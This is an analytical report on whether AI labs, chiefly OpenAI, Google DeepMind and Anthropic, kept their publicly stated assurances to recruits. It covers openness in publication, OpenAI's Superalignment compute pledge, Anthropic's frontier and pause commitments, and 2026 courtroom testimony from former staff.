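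In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that he had not said publicly whether the turmoil at Meta was a factor. He also rejects the idea that large language models lead to human-level AI, which put him in scientific disagreement with the company, so his exit can't be read simply as a protest over papers. The case is still relevant to recruits elsewhere because Meta could change the rules by adding a review, even though FAIR had a famous director who believed in openness and a decade of open practice.

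### Google DeepMind's tighter review

DeepMind had a similar record of publishing, but there is less evidence of anything resembling a promise to its staff. One person told Sifted that the idea at first was that staff would do nothing but research, and "it wouldn't be about making money", which describes freedom from commercial work rather than freedom to publish. The laboratory routinely published its research, and in 2022 it accounted for 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers. Such a record can create a psychological contract even if nobody discussed publishing at an interview.

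The Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher could not imagine the laboratory "putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and any competitor could use it.

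A six-month delay protects a technical lead, and a recruit who knows that Google sells AI products might accept it. Other reported decisions are harder to defend to a scientist. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the laboratory held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If so, the laboratory was also using the review to decide which results the public would see. The seven scientists were anonymous, but they are unlikely to have all invented the same rules.

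By July 2026 Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors, whose work on protein structure had won a Nobel, as it overhauled its research strategy (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). In August Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive, after what Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) called a groundswell of pushback from employees and several prominent departures. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Someone considering a job there has reason to ask whether that autonomy covers publication, since a laboratory can choose its own research topics and still need several signatures before it publishes the results.

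### Could the leaders have foreseen it?

A lab accused of breaking its word on openness might argue that in 2015 nobody knew how dangerous or valuable these systems would become, and that any responsible company would have published less once safety risks and fierce competition arrived. If that is right, the lab was sincere when it described its policy to recruits, and the policy later became untenable.

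OpenAI's own correspondence shows that at least two of its founders foresaw that safety could be a reason not to publish. Altman raised the question of what not to release in June 2015, six months before the launch, and Sutskever set out the full argument for secrecy in January 2016.

Competition appeared later as a reason for secrecy, but still before the Charter. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI ambitions and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied, "100% agreed." In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, argued that a lab too small to compete with Google might be "helping them out 'for free'" by doing its research in the open. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". Two months later, in his draft of the Charter,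 Altman gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less and did not mention competition. Competition became the stated reason for dropping open source in 2022.

That omission may be innocent. Brockman and Sutskever had not endorsed Karpathy's argument, and "security" could cover theft by a rival. The two reasons also overlap, since OpenAI feared a race to build AGI and sharing methods with competitors might speed one up. But a recruit who read the Charter in 2018 would have expected OpenAI to withhold research because it was dangerous, and could reasonably feel misled to learn that it also did so to keep Google from benefiting.

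OpenAI's leaders probably did not foresee how large the business would become. When it announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI still said it was focused on developing technology rather than commercial products. It would be unfair to expect a recruiter in 2016 to have predicted ChatGPT, or the pressure to protect a product with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI would also have difficulty claiming that it didn't expect to become less open. In its public answer to Musk, it argued that the founders had always understood this would happen, and it published Sutskever's email as evidence. A researcher who joined in the spring of 2016 could accept that account and still ask why OpenAI mentioned only the encouragement to publish in the announcement that attracted her.

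## Whether OpenAI staff were promised that safety would come first

Most of what OpenAI told recruits about control and publishing was too vague to measure, but in July 2023 it made a measurable promise about safety. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and dedicated a fifth of its computing power to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. They wrote the announcement and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years.

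They also asked machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, telling them "this is your time to make the switch". Applicants had good reason to care about computing power, or "compute", because the team's plan depended on having enough of it. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

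### The wording of the 20 percent pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement, in different words. At the top, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the same compute would go "over the next four years" to the whole problem of aligning superintelligence.

Both versions limit the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it didn't cover chips that OpenAI secured later. The second version adds a four-year period but no schedule. The two also differ on who would get the computing power. In the first, "this effort" most naturally means the new team. After the second, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute", which would let it count other teams' work towards the 20 percent.

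People at the time took the pledge to promise more than its wording required. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the pledge as 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported the next day. A candidate who saw his tweet would have had little reason to check the announcement for limits.

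Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had told its members whether the promised 20 percent meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, then doubled its total capacity every year. It would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the four years, or 1,500 in total.

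| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 percent of everything, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

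The first two readings both fit the announcement, but alignment work would get four times as much computing power under one as under the other. Even under the more generous one, it would get only about a twentieth of OpenAI's computing power over the period. If an applicant expected a fifth of all the company's chips to be used for alignment in 2027, OpenAI had not offered that.

### What the team received

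OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. It reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI had never given it the promised computing power. The team had received far less, through the ordinary computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

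All of these people agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the pledge meant 20 percent every year, OpenAI clearly broke it, since the team in the example should have had about 17 units by mid-May 2024. If it meant 5 percent a year, the team was due only about 4 units by then, and would have been nowhere near 20 percent even if it had received them all. If OpenAI could leave most of the computing power to the end, it owed less than 1 unit by then and has until July 2027 to provide the rest, perhaps through other teams.

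That last defence is an implausible account of what applicants were told. OpenAI was trying to persuade people to change fields, and a reasonable reader would not have guessed that the team might have to wait three years for most of its resources. The refused requests are awkward for OpenAI however its promise is interpreted. If it had set aside a large reserve for this problem, it could have let the team use some of it early, unless leaders thought the team's projects were poor.

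Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. Another said that the team had faced a shortage from the start. A shortage from the start would suggest that OpenAI never planned to deliver much, while a later one would be consistent with a sincere promise that went unmet after Sutskever lost influence. The sources thought he was the only team member with enough standing to secure its share, and a promise that depends on one executive's standing gives new recruits very little security.

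The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity, so readers can't assess them individually. But they gave Kahn details that the company could have contradicted, including the names of executives. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

The 2026 trial doesn't seem to have produced an accounting of the 20 percent. Sutskever told the court that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had led the team, and his praise is evidence of how seriously he took its work but doesn't show what OpenAI gave it.

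### The resignations of Jan Leike and Miles Brundage

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder. He also wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research.

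His complaint about computing power is first-hand and fairly modest. "Sometimes" and "the past few months" describe a problem that came and went or grew, and he didn't give a figure or accuse anyone of breaking the 20 percent pledge. When he wrote about joining, he gave his own judgement of OpenAI and didn't mention an assurance from anyone there. He was also one of the two people who wrote the pledge. Someone he interviewed in the autumn of 2023 would have heard about the computing power from a person who probably believed in it but needed other executives to provide it.

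Altman and Brockman replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". In the parts Kahn quoted, they promised rigorous testing and world-class security but did not discuss the missing computing power. By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) thought the new job sounded almost identical to the old one and suggested that a lab's record on safety might become more important in recruiting. One researcher's move is not enough to establish such a trend, but it does suggest that Leike had lost confidence in OpenAI rather than in the research.

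Brundage's departure in October 2024 is weaker evidence about resources. He led the AGI readiness team, which OpenAI disbanded as he left. In his leaving statement he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He wasn't accusing OpenAI there of withholding something it had promised him, but his assessment makes it harder to explain why OpenAI closed the team in charge of preparing for AGI.

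### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to the stand on 7 May 2026. She had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and signed the former employees' amicus brief. She told the jury that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her to the company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The press accounts of her testimony don't mention a recruiter or executive assuring her that safety would come before products.

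Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she began on the "applied" team, the one closest to OpenAI's products, and later moved to policy research and AGI readiness because she found them "more interesting". Having started there, she knew from her first day that OpenAI had a commercial side. The readiness team considered the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried particularly that a few companies would end up controlling most of the world's AI capability.

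Campbell said OpenAI's culture changed as the company shifted from research to products. When she arrived, it was a place to talk about AGI safety, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She had nevertheless signed the staff letter demanding that return. She said she had expected OpenAI to fall apart without Altman and its employees to end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She gave this explanation two and a half years later, but it supports the view that people could sign the letter and still care about OpenAI's mission.

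In late 2024 Campbell learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. The company let team members look for other jobs there, but about half left instead, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report. Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left too. She told the jury that it "would be difficult to achieve the mission" without such work.

According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell testified that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team, but OpenAI had disbanded it that May. The newspaper paraphrased her, and a reporter summarising two closures could easily have confused their dates. Business Insider reported that OpenAI eliminated both teams but gave no date. Only the court transcript could show whether the error was Campbell's or the reporter's. If Campbell made it, she was wrong by several months about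 the end of a team she didn't belong to, which is a reason to be careful with her other dates but hardly affects what she said about her own team.

Business Insider also reports her testimony that OpenAI already had two long-term safety teams when she started in 2021. The Superalignment team was not formed until July 2023, though OpenAI had an earlier alignment team whose members joined it. She may have used the later names for earlier groups.

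In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell accepted that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer makes sense for policy research, which needs few chips, but not for the Superalignment team, whose members planned to use computing power on a huge scale and complained about having too little. OpenAI could fairly argue that commercial deals paid for chips that safety researchers also needed, although it would then have to explain why its leaders kept refusing the team's requests.

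Campbell also conceded that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Musk's side had called her and the concession didn't help them, so it is some evidence that she was candid. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, then withdrew the question after an objection. Lopatto wondered the same thing, because Campbell was neither an executive nor a director and hadn't seen any decisions about Musk's donations. That limited her usefulness to Musk, but an ordinary employee is a good witness to how OpenAI seemed to the people it hired.

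### Joshua Achiam's testimony

OpenAI called its own long-serving safety researcher, Joshua Achiam, as a witness. He joined as an intern in summer 2017 and became a full-time employee that December. When he testified on 13 May 2026, he was the company's "chief futurist", studying the wider effects of AI on society, the economy and security. He described the job as "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

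Achiam remembered that OpenAI had about 50 people in 2017, most of them doctoral students or recent graduates, and felt like an extension of a university laboratory. Sutskever would climb on tables to give speeches about the approaching future.

Most of Achiam's reported testimony concerned a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Musk feared that DeepMind would reach AGI first, and Achiam got the impression that Musk wanted to race to build it. Achiam told him in front of 50 or 60 colleagues that this was unsafe. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam told the jury. The American Bazaar reported that his colleagues Dario Amodei and David Luan later gave him a joke trophy engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety", which the judge declined to admit as evidence. Musk had denied calling anyone a jackass, though he thought he might have told someone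 not to be one.

OpenAI used the story to damage Musk's reputation as a champion of safety. The story is also decent evidence of the culture at the time, since a junior researcher felt able to challenge a founder about safety and his colleagues rewarded him for it. But staff create a culture together, and the trophy doesn't commit the company to anything. Amodei, who was one of the people who gave Achiam the trophy, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. According to Lazzaro, he left over concerns that OpenAI was putting commercialisation ahead of safety, a conclusion much like the one Campbell reached four years later.

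In cross-examination, Musk's lawyer raised Achiam's stake in OpenAI and suggested that Achiam had also had tense exchanges with Brockman. Achiam agreed that good managers can push hard enough to make people angry, KTVU reported. The lawyer also quoted a January 2025 tweet in which Achiam said he believed Musk was doing his best for humanity. Achiam answered that Musk had since done things that undermined his confidence, according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

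Achiam's and Campbell's accounts conflict less than the lawyers' use of them suggests, and both could be accurate. Achiam described OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and his continuing belief in its mission, while Campbell described a change between 2021 and 2024. In the published reports, Achiam neither denies that the company became more commercial nor discusses the 20 percent pledge. His strongest evidence for OpenAI is that he stayed for more than eight years, although he too had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

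### Which statements were assurances?

The 20 percent pledge was an assurance, because OpenAI published it on its website, stated an amount and a period, and used it to attract applicants. The schedule was vague, so it is hard to say how much computing power OpenAI owed in any one year, but a recruit could still reasonably expect the team to have priority when it asked for chips. The goal of solving the problem in four years was not an assurance. OpenAI called it "incredibly ambitious" and said that success wasn't guaranteed, so a recruit would have no complaint if the research merely failed.

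Few people could have joined OpenAI because of the pledge. Only those who joined between July 2023 and May 2024 could have done so, and many of the team's members had moved from other parts of the company. Leike, Brundage, Campbell and Achiam had all joined earlier. The pledge may have persuaded some existing staff to stay, but none of these four is reported to have said that they stayed because of it.

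A researcher who moved to California for the team would have a better legal claim than one who had relied on nonprofit control, because the pledge of computing power concerned resources for the job itself. She would still have to show that when OpenAI made the offer, it did not intend to provide the computing power. The person who told Kahn that the shortage existed from the start might help her show this, as might internal budgets from summer 2023.

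For people who joined earlier, the nearest thing to an assurance was the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised little about everyday safety work. Campbell remembers a company that talked about AGI safety, and Achiam remembers colleagues who admired him for raising it, but those conditions could change without anyone breaking a promise. Recruits may well have cared more about those conditions than about the Charter. If an interviewer told Campbell in 2021 that safety research would always have a protected place at OpenAI, that would be an assurance, but she is not reported to have described such a conversation.

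### Does closing a team change a company's priorities?

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, gave the company's best answer to Campbell. He testified that "it has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety" and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He said other teams now did some of the research that the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams used to do. Companies often reorganise, and a safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may have more influence than one in a separate group. OpenAI had also said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute.

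Kolter's figure of 200 included people working on guardrails, monitoring and investigations, a broader range of work than the pledge covered. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the Superalignment work as "in addition to" its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. OpenAI could employ more safety staff every year and still do less research on controlling superintelligence. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the old teams' research, but he didn't say how much had stopped.

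In May 2024, according to Kahn's summary, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman planned to put much greater emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make more powerful future models safe. That may have been sensible, since tests on real models can find problems that theory misses. But the 2023 recruits had come to work on the future models, so for them the priority had changed as well as the team.

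In September 2024, OpenAI created a mission alignment team under Achiam to promote its aim of benefiting all of humanity. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Any one of these closures could be routine reorganization, but three in two years, all of teams concerned with the long term or the mission, are harder to dismiss. They still don't show how much of the work survived.

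Decisions in which safety and speed conflicted are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the number of teams. Kolter, who chairs the board's safety and security committee, said it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. This counts in the company's favour, though it would count for more if he had said how long the delays lasted. As evidence against the company, the former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly told others that the legal department had excused the GPT-4 Turbo model from internal safety review before its launch in India. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. The refusals of computing power also count against the company, because each time OpenAI's leaders had to choose between the Superalignment team and another use for the chips.

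## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff say they were told

Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. They knew why the founders had left OpenAI, so they could expect Anthropic to behave differently before anyone there had promised them anything.

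Amodei agrees that this reputation helped with hiring. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that he wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many had joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected what X was. In 2024 he described asking them to put their reasons in a document. Such documents would be strong evidence of why people joined, because new hires would have written them at the time and before any dispute. They would also be slanted, since new hires knew Amodei wanted rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices. None is known to be public.

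### Who says Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

The longest-running argument about Anthropic's early assurances is over whether the company promised not to push forward the "frontier", meaning the most capable AI models in existence. Some people believed it had made this promise to avoid spurring its rivals to move faster. The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than competing models.

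Two early investors reportedly believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, said in a comment that he thought this was the company's explicit policy, but the comment is no longer online and is known only through people who read it. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. Singh has not published his own account.

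The writer Gwern Branwen, who was neither an investor nor an employee, gave the most detailed version. He recalled discussing Anthropic's plans at length with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood them, the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best models", and would wait for a competitor to raise the public standard before catching up.

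Staff remember it differently. Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and now leads its alignment science work, talked regularly with senior staff before he was hired. He wrote in 2024 that he had never heard any of them say the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. The strategy he heard about was "more amorphous": the company would think carefully about when to release models, and would improve their capabilities for the sake of safety.

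Another participant in that discussion replied that a different Anthropic employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger read the employee's words privately and disputed that summary. He accepted that people at Anthropic had talked about being careful with releases, but described what they said as "just general thoughts about strategy". Other employees later told a critic at a social event that there had never been an explicit commitment, although not pushing the frontier might have been one of their "de facto strategic priorities" a couple of years earlier.

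| Who | Connection to Anthropic | When they heard about the plans | What they recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor | Not public | An explicit policy of not advancing the frontier |
| Nishad Singh | Early investor | Probably before FTX collapsed in November 2022 | The same, according to a critic of the company |
| Gwern Branwen | None | Late October 2022 | Building frontier models, but releasing only second-best ones |
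| Unnamed employee | Staff | 2022 | That the idea was widespread, according to someone else, whose summary Hubinger disputes |
| Evan Hubinger | Staff since 2023 | Before and after joining | Careful releases, but no commitment |
| Employees at a social event | Staff | Not public | Possibly a priority, but never an explicit commitment |

Everyone named here who recalls a commitment was an investor or an outsider. The critic who reported Singh's impression alleges that Anthropic's leaders also made the promise to prospective employees, but doesn't identify any of them. No named employee has publicly said that a recruiter or founder made that promise during hiring. The investors' accounts are still relevant, because Amodei might well have described his plans to recruits in similar terms. But a philanthropic investor worried about an AI race had an obvious reason to ask about releases, while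 an engineer might have asked about the research or the pay.

### "Behind" the frontier or "on" it

One participant in the 2024 argument suggested there had been an atmosphere of "Anthropic intends to stay behind the frontier", when the company's actual statements were closer to "stay on the frontier". The plan Branwen described includes both, because Anthropic would have frontier models in its laboratory but sell only models that were behind the frontier.

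Suppose Amodei had told two people in 2022, "We need models as good as anyone's, because that's where the safety problems will appear. But we don't want to be the ones who speed everyone up." A researcher who wanted to study powerful models might remember him saying that Anthropic would stay on the frontier, while an investor who feared a race might remember him saying that it would stay behind. If the investor also took "we don't want to" as "we won't", he would remember being given an assurance when Amodei had only stated an aim.

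Anthropic's public statements from the period also combined restraint with a case for staying near the frontier. In an early podcast interview, Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead", but also that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". In March 2023 the company explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Because Anthropic had held back a model, it is easier to believe that Moskovitz and Branwen heard something close to what they remember. But in the same statement, Anthropic warned against being so cautious that safety research fell far behind the frontier.

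The plan may also have changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after Branwen's conversation. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed, but that once it happened "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier." A change of plan might explain why an investor from 2021 or 2022 and an employee from 2023 disagree. It doesn't fully explain Hubinger's account, because some of his conversations with senior staff took place before he joined.

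A less innocent explanation is that Anthropic told different people what they wanted to hear. In a leaked pitch to investors, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Branwen thought this was compatible with what Amodei had told him, since a company can be far ahead in its laboratory without releasing its best model. Others doubted that investors would put in billions if they expected the company's products always to be second-best. The pitch is a record from the time, which gives it an advantage over anyone's memory. At the least, Anthropic emphasised winning to commercial investors in a way that Moskovitz and Branwen don't recall.

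Even if there was a promise, it is unclear when Anthropic broke it. Claude 3 came out a year after OpenAI's GPT-4. It beat GPT-4 on some tests but did worse than a later version of GPT-4 on others, so its release may have been consistent with the plan Branwen described. By October 2026 none of that plan remained. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that his strategy of raising standards across the industry is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. He said Anthropic had held its basic theory for many years, but he described the advantage of being at the frontier as a lesson he had "learned repeatedly", so he may have been less sure of it in 2022.

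Someone who joined in 2022 because Anthropic would release only second-best models could fairly say that the company had reversed its policy. The evidence that it broke a promise to them is much weaker. The evidence suggests that leaders discussed holding back fairly openly as an aim, and that some listeners took it as a commitment.

### A recruit's account from 2022

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic from late 2022 until the spring of 2023, when it had about forty staff, so he was hired around the time of Branwen's conversation with Amodei. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov 2026), he recalls leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. Then an Anthropic co-founder invited him into his office to talk about how to make AI go well. When Vendrov said the government would act far too late, the co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching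 closely and that he spoke to them regularly. Vendrov writes, "In retrospect, that was the moment I decided to join."

The co-founder was describing the present and promised nothing, but his answer settled the matter. Vendrov doesn't mention any promise about the frontier. That is only weak evidence that nobody made one, because he chose the emotionally intense moments and left out anything that might breach his confidentiality agreements. He recalls that by November he understood the plan was to earn revenue, raise more money and train bigger models. His recollection fits Branwen's account of what Anthropic would build, but doesn't cover what it would release.

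Vendrov's clearest complaint is that he was told he could help set the strategy for deploying AI beneficially, but found that others had already made most of the decisions and that the company was pursuing uses such as automating customer support. This is closer to a broken assurance than anything staff have said about the frontier. It also concerns the character of the work, which the California Labor Code covers, although Vendrov doesn't allege that anyone knowingly misled him.

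He was writing more than three years later and says he took very few notes at the time. He gives only the gist of conversations and changed some identifying details. The few journal entries he quotes are about his mood and his worries about AI, so they don't confirm what anyone said when recruiting him.

Vendrov also shows how much recruits' reasons for joining could differ in a company of forty. At lunch one day, somebody said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. His teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was "really cool". After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

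### The commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic gave recruits a much firmer commitment than talk about the frontier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. For example, if a new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon and the company had not yet secured it against theft and misuse, Anthropic was supposed to stop work on more powerful models.

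The pause commitment was an assurance because Anthropic published it and said what it would do under a stated condition. In 2024, Hubinger contrasted it with the earlier, vaguer strategy, writing that the company would "scale and deploy only within the confines" of the policy. Anyone who joined after reading that could reasonably expect the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

The policy also had two large gaps. First, Anthropic's own leaders would decide whether the safeguards were good enough, so critics predicted that the company might one day insist it had met its own standard when outsiders expected it to pause. Second, the board could change the policy, so a recruit who read the whole document would have known that the commitment might not last. OpenAI's staff could similarly have known in 2019 that their company's structure might change.

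Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Meyer reports in *Mission as Management* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME it had been "naive" to expect bright lines between safe and dangerous models, and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

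Kaplan's first reason, what the company had learned, is believable because researchers knew far less in 2023 about how to test models for dangerous abilities. His second is harder for a recruit to accept, because Anthropic already had fierce competitors in September 2023, and a commitment to stop unilaterally is valuable mainly because it applies when others don't stop. If the company would keep the commitment only while its rivals were also careful, it should have told recruits that.

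There is little public evidence that anyone joined because of the pause commitment. Amodei's remark about "practice X" comes closest to an acknowledgement from the company, but he didn't say what X was. The commitment was among Anthropic's best-known safety practices, so it probably persuaded some people, but a candidate could also have had the company's safety research or political positions in mind. An employee's claim to have relied on the commitment would be much stronger if they could produce one of the documents that Amodei asks new hires to write.

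Most of today's employees could not have relied on the commitment when they joined. Meyer put Anthropic's staff at 2,500 shortly after it changed the policy, and Fore put it at 5,300 in December 2026. So at least 2,800 of the 5,300, or 53 percent, must have joined after the change, and more if anyone left. Only people hired between September 2023 and February 2026 could have accepted a job while the written commitment was in force.

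Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop in some circumstances. In his post of November 2026 he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That last clause is worded as an assurance, and it comes from the person best placed to keep it. But it is much weaker than the 2023 policy, which required a pause if specific safeguards were missing, even if everyone at the company was optimistic. Under the new wording, Anthropic would stop only if its leaders concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

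### The culture interview

Everyone who applies to Anthropic has a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop*, an August 2026 report on the company's hiring. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. These accounts may all be accurate, because a former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script the interviews.

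TIME had published a narrower version a few months earlier. As Meyer relays it, interviewers asked whether candidates were willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic decided not to release models because it couldn't guarantee they were safe. Withholding a model is a much smaller step than abandoning the business, so candidates might infer different things from the two versions.

Anthropic's interviewer asks what the candidate would accept but doesn't say what the company would do, so the question isn't a promise. The candidate accepts a possible loss, as employees did in OpenAI's 2019 paperwork, but that paperwork also included an obligation on OpenAI's part.

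Few companies ask engineers to imagine their shares becoming worthless, and it would be odd for Anthropic to ask this if its leaders had ruled out ever making a choice that could have that result. A candidate could fairly conclude that people at Anthropic take the possibility seriously, but not that they had decided when they would stop, or that the interviewer, an ordinary employee nominated for the task, could speak for them.

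The question also affects who gets hired. An anonymous poster on Blind, a website where people discuss their employers, said they told the interviewer they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If Anthropic favours people who are willing to lose their money for safety, it will employ many who expect the company to make the same sacrifice if necessary, and who are the most likely to feel betrayed if it doesn't. The interview could therefore create a strong psychological contract without anyone making a promise.

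Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the interview process. According to posts on Blind, candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if Anthropic always had the interview but added the question later, perhaps after the two former employees had stopped interviewing.

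The company also seems to have tested people's attitude to money in another way in 2022. Vendrov recalls that a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and said all the co-founders had made the pledge. He found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes.

When candidates heard the stock question in 2025, Anthropic had a published policy under which it might have to stop. The company had withdrawn that pause commitment by the summer of 2026, so the same question was then about a sacrifice that Anthropic's leaders might choose to make but had not committed to making.

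### Jacob Coxon and other critics in 2026

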